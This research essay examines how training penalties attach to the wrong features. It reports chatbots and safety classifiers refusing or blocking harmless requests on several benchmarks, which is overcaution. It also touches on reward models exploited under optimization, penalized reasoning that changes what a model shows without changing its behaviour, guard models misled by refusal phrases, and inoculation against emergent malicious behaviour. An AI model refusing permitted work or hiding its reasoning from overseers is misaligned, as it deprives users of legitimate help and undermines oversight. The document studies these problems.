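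Recent chatbots refuse few of the harmless requests in XSTest. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of them. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of the harmless requests in Anthropic's own test, mainly ones about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. Rates can be far higher on specialized tests, such as *RefusalBench* (2026), which asks about biological research, and *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models can simulate environments in text.

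| Test | Model | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench-Hard | Claude Opus 5 | 23.6% |
| *RefusalBench*, harmless questions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.7% |
| *RefusalBench*, harmless questions | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% |
| *GlobeBench* | Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.4% |
| *GlobeBench* | Claude Fable 5 | 80.2% |

The rate for Opus 4.7 comes from only 12 questions, asked five times each, so it depends heavily on which questions the researchers chose. Still, a developer who checked only XSTest would have missed most of this.

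Some of these refusals don't come from the chatbot. On OR-Bench-Hard, a separate classifier blocked 17.4% of the requests before they reached Opus 5, which refused a further 6.2%. In *GlobeBench*, 99.4% of the refusals cited restrictions on cyber content. Retraining the chatbot would not remove a classifier's blocks. This distinction may also explain how Anthropic can describe Opus 5 as having among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

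A classifier can have a misplaced penalty too, but it may also block harmless requests because its developer set a low threshold. Anthropic says it deliberately chose a wider safety margin for Claude Fable 5.1, and that the classifiers will continue to block some harmless uses. If the threshold is the only problem, the harmless requests that the classifier blocks should still score as less dangerous than the harmful ones. If the penalty is misplaced, harmless requests with an alarming word may score as more dangerous than harmful requests without one, in which case no threshold can separate them.

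The same distinction matters when a new model refuses more requests. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests in cyber-related coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refuses more harmless ones. It may just be more cautious, without being any better or worse at recognizing harm.

Other results suggest that features unrelated to harm affect refusals. Amazon Nova Pro refused 0.6% of the *RefusalBench* prompts in their original form but 86.7% in one alternative framing. In *GlobeBench*, Claude Opus 5 refused 72.6% of the items that reached back more than 40 turns in an interaction, compared with 40.7% of the others. For its successor, Opus 5.5, the difference was only about three percentage points. Long interactions may also contain more material that could trigger a refusal, so adding harmless turns to a short interaction would show whether length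 itself matters.

### Which parts of a request trigger a refusal

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, looked for the source of such refusals in the training data. They took the harmful requests used in safety training and had GPT-4o remove the harm but keep everything else. For instance, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about opening it legally and securely. They then paraphrased the harmless versions more and more loosely, and measured how often a Llama 3 model refused them before it had any safety training and after it learned to refuse the harmful originals.

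| Harmless request | Before training | After training on refusals only | After training that also included harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original with the harm removed | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Close paraphrase | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| Looser paraphrase | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Loosest paraphrase | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The low refusal rates before training show that the training caused the refusals. But the column for refusals only is weak evidence about particular words, because a model that has seen nothing but refusals can fit its data by refusing everything. In the last column, which is more informative, refusals became less common as the wording became less similar to the harmful originals. This supports Xue and colleagues' view that harmless parts of those requests had become triggers.

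Particular phrases triggering refusals can't be the whole explanation. In another run that included a large, general set of harmless requests, the same model refused 95.8% of grade-school maths problems, which have little in common with requests for help with a burglary. The model may have learned to refuse anything that didn't resemble the harmless examples. To distinguish between these explanations, one could train one copy of the model to refuse requests about burglary and another to refuse requests about fraud, then test both on harmless versions of each. If particular phrases are the triggers, each copy should refuse more of the harmless requests derived from its own training data.

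### How to carry out an audit

The methods complement one another, and most need only the finished model and some patience:

1. List the feature that the penalty should follow and any others that might have accompanied it. For a reward model, score the whole vocabulary on a few short prompts, and read the highest- and lowest-scoring longer answers, to find features that nobody thought of.
2. Write pairs of texts that differ in only one feature, and have people check that nothing else has changed. Add the feature to some texts and remove it from others.
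3. Cross each suspected feature with the intended one, as in the table of alarming words and harmful requests. For single words, reverse the question as well.
4. If a chatbot sits behind a classifier, record which of them refused.
5. Run the same tests on the model from before the penalty training. The difference is what that training added.
6. Count the training pairs in which only the rejected answer has the feature and those in which only the preferred one does. Compare the logarithm of their ratio with the average change in score from step 2.
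7. Show the pairs from step 2 to new judges without telling them which feature changed.
8. Train a small chatbot against the reward model and read its highest-scoring answers. Failures like those of Tien and colleagues' robots may not appear until something tries to maximize the score.

The clearest sign of a misplaced penalty is that removing the spurious feature rescues a bad answer. If a reward model accepts an insult once it is short enough, at least part of the penalty has attached to length. Another sign is a score that falls when the feature appears in an answer that judges consider just as good as before. The remaining results help to identify the source:

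| Result | Most likely source |
|---|---|
| The model had the same penalty before training | Earlier training |
| Rejected answers contain the feature more often, but judges don't mind it | The choice of training examples |
| Judges mark an answer down when only this feature changes | The judges' preferences |
| The penalty is much larger than the counts imply, or changes with the base model | The learner's bias |

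More than one of these can apply to the same penalty. The counts in step 6 are only a rough guide, because a feature can take on some of the penalty that belongs to features that usually appear with it. If the last row applies, retraining with the preferred and rejected answers swapped would show whether the bias is selective or due only to availability.

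## Choosing the kind, timing and target of a penalty

Someone who finds a misplaced penalty can train the learner again after changing the kind of penalty, when it arrives or which part of the learner's behaviour it follows. Wildlife managers have faced the same choices with predators, and their results show how easily a penalty can deter a learner from the wrong thing.

### Coyotes and sheep

In the 1970s, Carl Gustavson, John Garcia and others proposed protecting sheep by making coyotes ill. Ranchers would lace sheep meat with lithium chloride, the drug that had sickened some of Garcia's rats, and leave it on their pastures. Coyotes that ate it and fell ill would come to dislike the taste of sheep and stop killing them. In a first trial with captive animals, treated coyotes did not catch and eat live lambs or rabbits, according to Conservation Evidence's *Coyote predation control by aversive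 conditioning*.

Gustavson, Jowsey and Milligan, in *A 3-Year Evaluation of Taste Aversion Coyote Control in Saskatchewan*, then followed ten flocks on working ranches. In 1975, before the programme, the ranchers reported losing an average of 12.7% of each flock to coyotes. In the next three years they reported 1.8%, 1.4% and 1.6%. Nearly half of the 1975 average came from one flock that lost 59% of its sheep. Without that flock, the average still fell from 7.6% to 1.0% in the programme's first year.

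The lack of an untreated group is a bigger problem. The ranchers had asked the province for help with coyotes, and losses bad enough to prompt such a request often fall the next year anyway. The programme also replaced an existing poison. Gustavson and colleagues concede that they can't show that taste aversion caused the drop, and estimate that a proper trial would have needed at least 35 full-time researchers.

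Jelinski, Rounds and Jowsey report in *Coyote Predation on Sheep, and Control by Aversive Conditioning in Saskatchewan* that losses at 16 sites in the same province fell from 4.0% of all animals to 1.5% in the first year of lithium baiting. But nearly all of the fall was in lambs. Coyotes killed 802 lambs the year before and 223 the year after, while adult sheep kills hardly changed (80 and 78). An aversion to the taste of sheep ought to have protected the adults too. The ranchers had also been advised to confine small lambs, which would have protected only the lambs. Jelinski and colleagues still think lithium was a major influence and report that most ranchers were lax about such measures, but the figures for adults make their conclusion less convincing.

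A 1978 trial in Alberta did have a comparison group. According to Littlewood's summary of *A field test of lithium chloride aversion to reduce coyote predation*, half of the farms received lithium baits and half received baits without the drug. The treated farms lost an average of 5.7 lambs and the others 7.5, a difference that was not statistically significant. Over the previous two years, the treated farms had averaged 8.4 and the others 7.8. The lithium may have had a modest benefit, but the trial does not support a reduction as large as the one in Saskatchewan.

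### What the coyotes learned to avoid

In the most informative experiment, Burns and Connolly (1980, *Lithium chloride bait aversion did not influence prey killing by coyotes*) mixed ground jackrabbit with lithium and sewed it into a jackrabbit's hide with the head and forefeet still attached. Four young coyotes ate these baits until they refused them. Each then entered a pen with a bait, a live jackrabbit and a live chicken.

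The treated coyotes ignored the baits for an average of four and a half days, but they killed 14 jackrabbits and 10 chickens, compared with 12 and 9 for four untreated coyotes. These totals are of limited use because the test continued until each coyote had killed at least three jackrabbits, so each group had to reach 12. The daily record is better evidence. A few of the eight coyotes held back on the first or second day, but after that every coyote killed daily. In a later experiment, according to Conservation Evidence, treated and untreated coyotes both took 2.7 days to kill a lamb.

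Burns and Connolly point out that coyotes hunt mainly by sight, so an aversion to a taste can't affect the attack. The aversion didn't stop the coyotes from eating what they had killed either, possibly because a warm, fresh jackrabbit doesn't taste or smell much like a cold bait. Lithium chloride is also salty, so saltiness accompanied the illness every time. At least some of the coyotes seem to have used this spurious feature to decide what to avoid, since two of the four ate the untreated heads and hides but left the treated meat.

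A larger dose made this worse. In a preliminary experiment, baits with 4 grams of lithium tasted saltier and made all three coyotes vomit, which got rid of the drug. These coyotes went back to untreated baits after 2.7 days on average, compared with 4.3 days for coyotes given 1 gram. With three animals per dose, the difference wasn't significant, but the larger dose showed no advantage.

Sterner (1995), in *Cue enhancement of lithium-chloride-induced mutton/sheep aversions in coyotes*, put a red collar, a bell and some cologne on both the bait and the live sheep to give them something in common. Two coyotes that had fallen ill from the marked baits took nine and six daily meetings to kill two marked sheep. Two others, which had eaten marked baits with ordinary salt, took two and five. Without the marks, lithium had no effect, and every coyote killed a sheep at each meeting. These results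 only hint that an aversion transfers better when the live prey has a feature the predator can notice before it attacks, because each group had just two coyotes and six meetings is barely more than five.

Another remedy is to make the penalty follow the unwanted act itself. Burns and Connolly cite a 1977 study by Milgram and others of rats that kill mice. When illness followed eating a mouse, the rats stopped eating mice but kept killing them. When it followed the killing, they killed less. But there is no easy way to make a wild coyote ill as it attacks, and Burns and Connolly considered the idea infeasible. Sea lions raise the same difficulty. *Animal Welfare in Predator Control* describes attempts to stop them taking trout by making them ill, but they vomited and carried on foraging.

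Shock is easier to deliver during an attack. An Animal Behavior Society page describes a tiger reserve in India where managers put out electrified dummies dressed as fishermen and honey collectors. A tiger that attacked one got a shock from something that looked like a person. Human deaths fell from 45 to 22 a year over the first three years, but as in Saskatchewan, a fall after a programme begins is only weak evidence that the programme caused it.

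Even a well-chosen penalty such as shock can suppress a behaviour without teaching lasting avoidance. *Limited evidence on the effectiveness of interventions to reduce livestock predation* describes a controlled study in which wolves with shock collars visited a baited site 85% less often than wolves whose collars gave no shock. Once the shocks stopped, there was no clear sign that the wolves still avoided the site.

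### Quolls, lizards, crocodiles and toads

Illness has worked better for teaching predators to avoid cane toads, a poisonous species spreading across northern Australia. Northern quolls, which are small marsupial predators, attack the toads and die, and whole quoll populations have disappeared after the toads arrived. O'Donnell, Webb and Shine (2010), in *Conditioned taste aversion enhances the survival of an endangered predator*, fed captive quolls dead toads containing thiabendazole, a drug that causes nausea. They then fitted these quolls and a group of untrained ones with radio collars and released them.

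The 31 trained quolls survived up to five times longer than untrained ones, according to Scientific American's *Don't eat that*. The blog post *teaching quoll that cane toads are bad* (2010) gives survival rates of 88% for trained males and 58% for untrained males, compared with 94% for trained females and 84% for untrained females. Untrained females seemed less inclined than untrained males to attack toads, so training made less difference to their survival.

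The quolls had at least two advantages over the coyotes. Their bait was a toad, which resembles a live toad more than the coyotes' ground meat resembles a running sheep. Toads were also new to them, whereas many coyotes had already eaten sheep without falling ill, and animals are slower to associate illness with a familiar food. The trial doesn't show whether the quolls used taste, smell or sight. But a quoll relying on taste alone would have to put a poisonous toad in its mouth to recognize it, so the survivors probably used smell or sight as well.

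The evidence from monitor lizards is mixed. *Choose your meals carefully if you need to coexist* cites yellow-spotted monitors that learned to refuse sausages made of toad flesh but later ate toads. It suggests the aversion was inconsistent or had faded. Another possible explanation is that the lizards associated the penalty with sausages rather than toads, much as the coyotes associated it with baits.

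The same paper found that monitors stop eating toads soon after toads arrive, and that local populations still refuse them 80 years later. It attributes this to taste aversion. About 40% of the monitors from areas without toads also refused a toad's leg, although they readily ate other food. If the lizards that accept toads die, the survivors will mostly be those that would have refused from the start, so learning may not explain the whole change.

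In *Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders*, researchers hung baits along waterways where toads and freshwater crocodiles meet. The wild crocodiles learned to avoid toad baits but still ate chicken. This distinction matters because they could instead have learned to avoid anything hanging from a stake. The researchers kept the ratio to fewer than two crocodiles per bait station so that no animal would eat too many baits and become very ill.

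### How illness reaches back to a meal

In all of these programmes, the animal felt ill only some time after eating. Garcia and his colleagues showed that rats could still learn to avoid saccharin when the drug that sickened them came up to 75 minutes after they drank it. According to American Scientist, most researchers at the time expected little or no learning after delays of more than a few seconds.

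Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025), in *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, looked for the mechanism in mice. The mice drank sweetened grape Kool-Aid and received a lithium injection 30 minutes later. Two days later, the mice that had been new to the drink avoided it, while those that had drunk it safely on four earlier days still preferred it to water.

The researchers then recorded individual neurons in the central amygdala, a brain region that receives signals about illness. They considered three ways the flavour could become linked to the illness there. Neurons that respond to the flavour might stay active until the illness begins. The illness might reactivate the same neurons. Or it might activate other neurons, which later become part of the memory.

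The recordings supported the second explanation. A new flavour activated 34% of the neurons, compared with 11% for water. Nearly all of them became less active once the mouse stopped drinking, so they did not stay active throughout. Half an hour later, the researchers stimulated the cells in the hindbrain that carry the illness signal. The neurons that had responded to the new flavour became active again, while those that had responded to water barely changed. By then the mice were in a different box, so the place where they had drunk could not have caused this.

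The flavour neurons that responded most to the illness signal also responded more strongly when the mice next tasted the drink. In mice without the hindbrain cells, illness no longer preferentially reactivated the flavour neurons, and learning was impaired. These results make it likely that the reactivation contributes to the aversion, although no experiment blocked the reactivation alone.

Something has to mark the right neurons during the quiet half hour. Zimmerman and colleagues found that new flavours, but not familiar ones, strongly raised the activity of the enzyme protein kinase A, which may leave neurons easier to excite. They propose this as the marker but have not shown that it is. *A cholinergic eligibility trace facilitates amygdala plasticity in flavour avoidance learning* (Fleming, Pauli and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence for another candidate, acetylcholine, a chemical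 signal that reaches the amygdala during both drinking and illness. Reducing its release weakened learning. Protein kinase A and acetylcholine could work together.

Other experiments suggest that the hindbrain cells do more than signal illness. In *Ingestion-activated CGRP neurons control learning but not satiety*, silencing the cells only while the animals drank prevented the aversion, even though the cells worked normally during the illness.

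*Reconceptualized Associative Learning* argues that learning across the long delay between taste and sickness needs no special rule, because the delay matters only relative to the usual time between such events. Laboratory rats that feel sick for the first time have lived for months without nausea, so an hour or two is very short by comparison. This could explain why one pairing is enough, but it doesn't explain why rats associate sickness with the taste more than with a light that was just as close in time.

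The recordings don't explain that either, because Zimmerman and colleagues compared new flavours with familiar ones and with water, but not with lights or noises. The recordings also don't show how precisely an animal links illness to one recent flavour rather than another.

### Late penalties in reinforcement learning

A program learning to play a game may receive a penalty only at the end, when it loses. Many methods reduce the penalty for earlier actions, multiplying it by a fixed factor for each step back in time. With a factor of 0.9, a final penalty of −1 counts as −0.35 for an action ten steps earlier and −0.01 for one 44 steps earlier.

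Another method gives each feature an eligibility trace, a number that rises when the feature appears and then fades. When an unexpected penalty arrives, each feature's weight changes by

learning rate × prediction error × trace

In the usual version, all traces fade at the same rate, so how much a feature is blamed for a penalty depends on how recently and how strongly it was present. The mice seem to use a more selective method, because a new flavour leaves a trace that a familiar one does not.

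Traces that fade at different rates could also produce some of the rats' bias. Suppose a noise has a learning rate of 0.5 and a trace that halves every minute, while a taste has a learning rate of 0.1 and a trace that loses 1% a minute. The table shows each cue's learning rate multiplied by its remaining trace.

| | Taste | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty arrives at once | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Penalty arrives after 30 minutes | 0.07 | Almost 0 |

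The order of the cues reverses even though neither cue is specially linked to either kind of penalty. Timing might therefore explain part of Garcia and Koelling's result, but probably not the similar bias with food and shock. If timing does contribute to their result, delaying the shock should make rats associate it more with the taste and less with the noise.

For a language model, fading credit can put the penalty on the wrong tokens. Suppose an answer of 500 tokens opens with an insult and ends with an apology, and a rater rejects it. If each token's share of the penalty is 0.99 times that of the token after it, the first token receives less than 1% as much as the last, so most of the penalty falls on the apology. GRPO, in its usual form with one score per answer, avoids this by giving every token the same credit or blame.

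### Penalizing the result or the step

Equal blame creates a different problem, because most of a bad answer may be harmless. The model has to find out which part was at fault by comparing many answers. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers receive +1 and the other half −1. The average push on a phrase is then the average score over all the answers, counting an answer as zero if it lacks the phrase:

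| Phrase | Share of bad answers | Share of good answers | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| An insult | 100% | 0% | −0.50 |
| "To be honest" | 70% | 30% | −0.20 |
| "For example" | 50% | 50% | 0 |

These figures are invented and leave out how a change to one token affects the others. The insult receives the most blame, but "to be honest" receives some too because it often accompanies insults. The pressure against the phrase would end once the chatbot stopped using insults, but by then it might rarely use the phrase.

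The averages also hide noise. With eight answers, chance alone would typically push "for example" up or down by about 0.25, half the size of the push on the insult. With 800 answers, this falls to about 0.025. More answers therefore protect harmless phrases that are unrelated to the insult, but not those that regularly appear with it.

A developer can instead penalize only the sentence that contains the insult. "To be honest" would then not be penalized unless it appeared in the same sentence. Milgram's experiment with mouse-killing rats made a similar change by moving the illness from the end of a sequence of acts to the act that mattered. But a person or another model has to identify the faulty sentence, and if they choose the wrong one, the mistake is more concentrated than if the whole answer were penalized. Some faults also can't be traced to a single sentence, as when every sentence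 is true but the answer as a whole misleads.

In mathematical reasoning, *GRAIL* and *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* give some support to concentrating penalties on selected parts of an answer. Zhu and colleagues also got good results by penalizing whole answers, but they had many automatically checked answers, which makes it easier to separate faulty steps from harmless ones.

Better accuracy doesn't show which features the model has learned to avoid. To compare the two targets, a developer could train two copies of a chatbot on the same examples, penalizing whole answers in one and single sentences in the other. Both copies would then answer new prompts where "to be honest" is appropriate and an insult is unlikely. If the first copy avoids the phrase more than the second, the penalty on whole answers has spread further. The developer should also check that the two penalties reduced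 insults equally, since a weaker penalty may spread less only because it has less effect overall.

Choosing the target carefully matters especially when a model writes out its reasoning, because penalizing that reasoning can change what the model shows without changing its behavior. In "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training" (September 2026), OpenAI keeps the model's reasoning from automated graders.

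### Does a penalty weaken whatever was active?

Shard theory is a research programme about how rewards and penalties shape what a learner values. It holds that feedback acts on the computations that were running when it arrived. *Shard Theory*, an overview of the programme, gives the example of a baby who happens to get a lollipop into its mouth. The taste of sugar strengthens whatever the brain was doing just before, so the baby becomes more likely to reach for bright red discs, without having formed a goal of getting reward. A penalty would make the computations that preceded it less likely to run again.

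The overview suggests that a brain might use a simple rule of strengthening everything that was active in the last 30 seconds but inactive just before that. It notes that this rule would also strengthen random twitches. But a twitch precedes a penalty about as often as a reward, so these effects should cancel out over time, as the chance effects on the phrase "for example" do.

One objection is that activity alone doesn't determine what a penalty does to a network. Suppose two parts of a network are equally active, and the score for writing an insult is 2 times the activity of the first minus 1 times the activity of the second, so the first part promotes the insult and the second suppresses it. A penalty lowers the score by lowering both weights, for example from 2 to 1.9 and from −1 to −1.1. The second part now suppresses the insult more strongly, although it was as active as the first when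 the penalty arrived.

The animal evidence raises a similar difficulty. Garcia and Koelling's rats tasted the water, saw the light and heard the clicks at the same time, yet they associated illness with the taste and shock with the light and clicks. In the mice, the flavour neurons had mostly gone quiet long before the illness, so a 30-second window would have missed their activity. The overview offers that window only as an example, and a defender could replace it with a rule that keeps longer traces and treats some cues differently. But then predictions of what a penalty attaches to would come mostly from that rule.

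A further problem, raised in the overview itself, is that people seem to get better at working out which past actions caused a bad outcome, sometimes long afterwards and without any new penalty. If fixed circuits determine which actions are blamed, it is hard to see how understanding the world better could make the blame more accurate. The overview suggests that people may learn to control what they think about, and so what they learn from, but says that the theory doesn't explain this well.

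## Arranging training examples so that the penalty attaches to the intended feature

Even a well-timed penalty can attach to the wrong feature if the training examples don't separate it from the right one. Suppose a model scores answers by adding two weighted features. One answer has a value of 1 for insult, the intended feature, and 3 for length, the spurious one. The developer wants this answer to score −1. Many pairs of weights would fit, but gradient descent from zero reaches the smallest, which are −0.1 for insult and −0.3 for length. Length then contributes 3 × −0.3 = −0.9, or 90% of the penalty.

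Now the developer adds an answer that is just as long but polite, with a score of 0. The only weights that fit both answers are −1 for insult and 0 for length. Length is as available as before, but its availability no longer affects which feature gets the penalty.

Availability still affects how long this takes. With a learning rate of 0.05, a model trained on only the first answer comes within 5% of the target after five steps. When it is trained on both, length still accounts for about three quarters of the penalty after five steps, and the insult weight takes 121 steps to come within 5% of −1. Stopping early can therefore leave the penalty on the wrong feature, as it can under the Rescorla-Wagner rule.

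### Matched pairs

The two answers form a matched pair because they differ only in the intended feature. A reward model can learn from them as a single comparison in which the polite answer is preferred. Both answers are the same length, so the comparison does not change the weight on length, and the whole penalty attaches to the insult.

For the same reason, matched comparisons can't remove a length penalty that the model has already learned from other data. In the first example, the polite answer's fixed score of 0 pulled the length weight back, but a comparison doesn't fix either answer's score.

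The editing is difficult because someone has to change one feature of a text and keep everything else the same, and the edits often leave traces. If one language model writes all the polite versions, its style becomes a new spurious feature. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports a related problem in preference data where one model wrote all the preferred answers and another wrote all the rejected ones. Models trained on such data got better at telling the two kinds of answer apart, but their own answers did not improve to match. Having the same editor rewrite both the insult and the polite version in each pair should remove most of these traces.

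### Tied pairs

A tied pair consists of two equally good answers that differ in spurious features. The developer adds it to the training data as an ordinary comparison but picks the winner at random.

Suppose a reward model has a length weight of −3 and is trained on a tie, labelled at random, in which one answer is longer by one unit. The model gives the shorter answer a 95% chance of winning. A label favouring the shorter answer therefore produces an update of only 0.05, making the weight more negative, while a label favouring the longer one produces an update of 0.95 towards zero. On average, ties move the weight towards zero, where the two updates are equal in size and cancel.

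Correcting for length directly has no such stopping point. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), training Google's Gemma 2 with one reward model made its answers 16% longer. When the researchers subtracted points for length from the reward model's scores, the answers were 10% shorter than before training. The average for exclamation marks also rose, from 0.50 to 0.66, so the correction seems to have strengthened another bias.

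Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, worked out when ordinary comparisons put weight on a spurious feature and how much ties reduce that weight. They identify two causes: preferred answers may have more of the spurious feature on average, or differences in the spurious feature may correlate with differences in the intended one. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because it has the same averages and correlations.

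The theorem holds "generically", which allows exceptions. An important exception occurs when raters' choices depend only on the intended feature and exactly follow the reward model's probability formula. With unlimited data, the spurious weight is then zero, provided the two features don't always vary together. The theorem therefore concerns data that depart from this formula, as real preference data probably do, for example because length slightly sways raters.

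For ties, the analysis gives a limit on how much of the spurious weight can remain:

remaining share ≤ α / (α + (1 − α) × k)

Here α is the share of ordinary comparisons in the training data, and k is the ratio of the spurious features' variation in the ties to their variation in the ordinary comparisons. With 10% ties and k = 1, up to 90% of the spurious weight can remain. If the spurious features vary five times as much in the ties (k = 5), the limit falls to 64%, and with 30% of such ties it falls to 32%. A few ties with large spurious differences can therefore lower the limit more than many ties with small ones.

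The proof assumes that the model adds up weighted features, that differences in score stay small, and that tied answers match exactly on the intended feature. It also needs a stability condition that rules out ties that indirectly increase the pressure towards spurious features. The formula assumes that all spurious features vary equally and independently.

A language model meets few of these conditions, so Moya and colleagues also tested ties on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model, by having it choose the better of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating helped determine which hotel was better. Irrelevant details such as building age and lobby size tracked quality almost perfectly in the training data. After training on 5,000 comparisons, the model chose correctly 64.1% of the time when the researchers reversed that correlation. Adding about 560 ties, or 10% of the enlarged set, raised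 accuracy by 11.4 percentage points. With as many ties as ordinary comparisons, accuracy reached 86.4%.

More data alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. In a separate run with 30% ties, accuracy under the reversed correlation was 86.7% when the irrelevant details differed sharply and independently of quality, and accuracy on ordinary test hotels stayed at about 92%. When the irrelevant details still followed the hotels' quality, accuracy under the reversed correlation was 76.9%. But the researchers knew every irrelevant detail and could make the contrast in each as large as possible, so these results are close to the best case for the method.

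### Choosing ties, and false ties

A tie has no effect if the model already scores both answers equally. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a model without ties, used it to score a pool of candidate ties, and kept those with the largest gaps between the two answers' scores. They then trained a new model from the same starting point with these ties included.

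| Accuracy with the correlation reversed | 500 random ties | 500 chosen ties |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Safe and unsafe answers with emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

On hotels, 300 chosen ties beat 750 random ones. The price is an extra training run and a pass through the whole pool.

Some ties increase a model's total reliance on spurious features. Suppose a model penalizes length with a weight of −3 and rewards emojis with a weight of +1. If the longer answer in a tie also has more emojis, training raises both weights, so length matters less but emojis matter more. In their linear experiments, the researchers could predict which ties would increase total reliance, but the calculation requires much more information than the two scores.

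A false tie is a more serious danger. If the judge overlooks a made-up citation and calls two answers equally good, the random labels teach the model that made-up citations don't matter. In the discussion of *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a commenter raises the case of a developer who can't observe quality itself, only a careful judgement of it. The reply concedes that ties can't take the model beyond that judgement, though they can reduce its reliance on cruder signs of quality. Choosing ties by the gap in their scores could make the problem worse, because a large gap may mean that the model has detected a real difference that the judge missed. The experiments couldn't test for this because the researchers built their ties by changing only irrelevant details.

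Developers who use ties don't have to list the spurious features, because any feature that differs between equally good answers can lose weight. A feature that never differs within a tie is unaffected, so developers who don't know which features are spurious should collect ties from varied sources.

### Giving more weight to rare combinations

If the data contain too few examples that separate the features, reweighting can make each of those examples count for more. Suppose the training set has 99 long insults for every long, polite answer. If the polite answer counts 99 times as much, the weights that fit every example are still −1 for insults and 0 for length, but the slowest part of learning becomes about 27 times as fast. Reweighting also changes the final weights if the model is too simple to fit every example or the labels contain errors.

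Relying so heavily on so few examples is risky because the model may memorize the one polite answer instead of learning that length is harmless, and a wrong label on that answer would count 99 times.

Reweighting also can't help when a combination is missing from the training data. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examines guard models, which check whether a chatbot's response is harmful. In one comparison, all seven models labeled some harmful responses harmless when a refusal phrase was put in front of them. One of the training sets had no harmful responses with refusal wording among its responses to harmful prompts, so reweighting could not have corrected the mistake. Another had 114, or 0.58% of the refusals in that part of the data. Each would need about 170 times the weight of a harmless refusal for the two groups to count equally.

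In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) use weights to cancel a whole style at once. They wanted a model to recall facts more accurately, so they trained it to prefer reference answers to its own. But about two thirds of the model's answers were factually correct and differed from the reference only in style. Ordinary training penalized those answers too and didn't improve accuracy.

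The method uses another language model to judge which rejected answers are wrong. When a rejected answer is correct, the method reverses the preference and weights the pair by p/(1 − p), where p is the share of rejected answers that are wrong. If a third are wrong, the weight is 0.5. The pairs with wrong answers then push style one way with a strength of 1/3, and the reversed pairs push it back with a strength of 2/3 × 0.5, which is also 1/3, so the two cancel. Accuracy improved with this change.

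The cancellation is exact only at the start of training, on average over the data, and if the difference in style is the same in every pair. Random labels on the correct answers would be gentler, because their effect fades as style stops influencing the model, while a reversed preference continues to have an effect. An early version of the method also discouraged the way the reference answers ended, and the model began repeating itself endlessly.

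### Harmless lookalikes in refusal training

If the harmful requests in refusal training contain alarming words and the harmless ones don't, a model can learn to refuse requests because of those words rather than because of the harm. The remedy is to add harmless requests with alarming words, paired with helpful answers. *FalseReject* (2025) offers 16,000 such requests in 44 categories, with 15,000 question-and-answer pairs for training.

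Xue and colleagues built their harmless lookalikes from triggers they had found in the harmful training requests, so the new examples matched what this model had likely learned. The lookalikes reduced over-refusal with far fewer examples than general harmless data needed, and the model still became safer against harmful requests. The approach won't find triggers that are absent from the harmful training requests, such as words the model linked with danger in pretraining.

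How many lookalikes a developer needs depends on how hard the intended feature is to learn, as in Cruz and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts for reinforcement learning and draws 10% of the harmless ones from OR-Bench, so lookalikes make up 5% of all prompts. If 80% of the harmful prompts, all the lookalikes and no other prompts contained an alarming word, 89% of the prompts with that word would still be harmful. The model would need a better understanding of harm to correct its errors on the lookalikes, but the word would remain a useful shortcut for the other prompts.

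Too many harmless requests with alarming words cause the opposite mistake. If "kill" appears in a larger share of the harmless requests than of the harmful ones, it becomes a sign of safety, and the chatbot may answer a harmful request because it contains the word. Keeping the two shares roughly equal avoids this. The training set also needs harmful requests without alarming words, or the chatbot will have little practice at refusing them.

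*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) changes the answers instead of the requests. A typical answer in safety training contains a refusal statement and a reason. Training on the reasons alone reduced refusals of harmless requests and rarely made the model less safe. A likely explanation is that the same refusal statement fits every harmful request, so the model can learn to produce it from a crude sign of danger, while a reason has to fit the particular request. Because safety did sometimes decline, a developer would need to retest the model on harmful requests.

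### Inoculation prompting

Examples that separate the features can be hard to find when every useful example also shows the unwanted behaviour. Inoculation prompting leaves the examples as they are and adds an instruction that asks for that behaviour. For one experiment in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), the researchers trained a model on insecure code, which can make a model malicious in other ways. During training, they told the model it was "a malicious, evil assistant". When they removed the instruction, the model very rarely behaved maliciously.

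In Kamin's blocking effect, a cue that already predicts an outcome reduces learning about other cues presented with it. This suggests why it could help to include an instruction that elicits the unwanted behaviour during training. The instruction already predicts the behaviour, so the model has less to learn. If the instruction raises the probability of insecure code from 5% to 80%, the push towards that code (one minus its probability) falls from 0.95 to 0.20. The model can also associate what it does learn with the instruction, which is absent in normal use.

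If this explanation is right, an instruction that produces more of the behaviour before training should leave less of it afterwards. Wichers and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*. A developer can therefore try many instructions on the model before training and train only with the most promising, rather than doing a training run for each.

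But some behaviours are hard to elicit. The instructions in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) often failed to produce the unwanted trait, perhaps because the original model refused harmful requests. The researchers tried ten rewordings of one instruction and got the best result by asking the model to play a "villainous and wicked advisor".

The larger problem is that the model still learns the behaviour. In the insecure code experiment, prompting the trained model with "You are evil" easily brought back the malicious behaviour, and even "You write secure code" brought back some of it. Examples that separate the features are therefore a better choice for a developer who wants the behaviour gone under every prompt.

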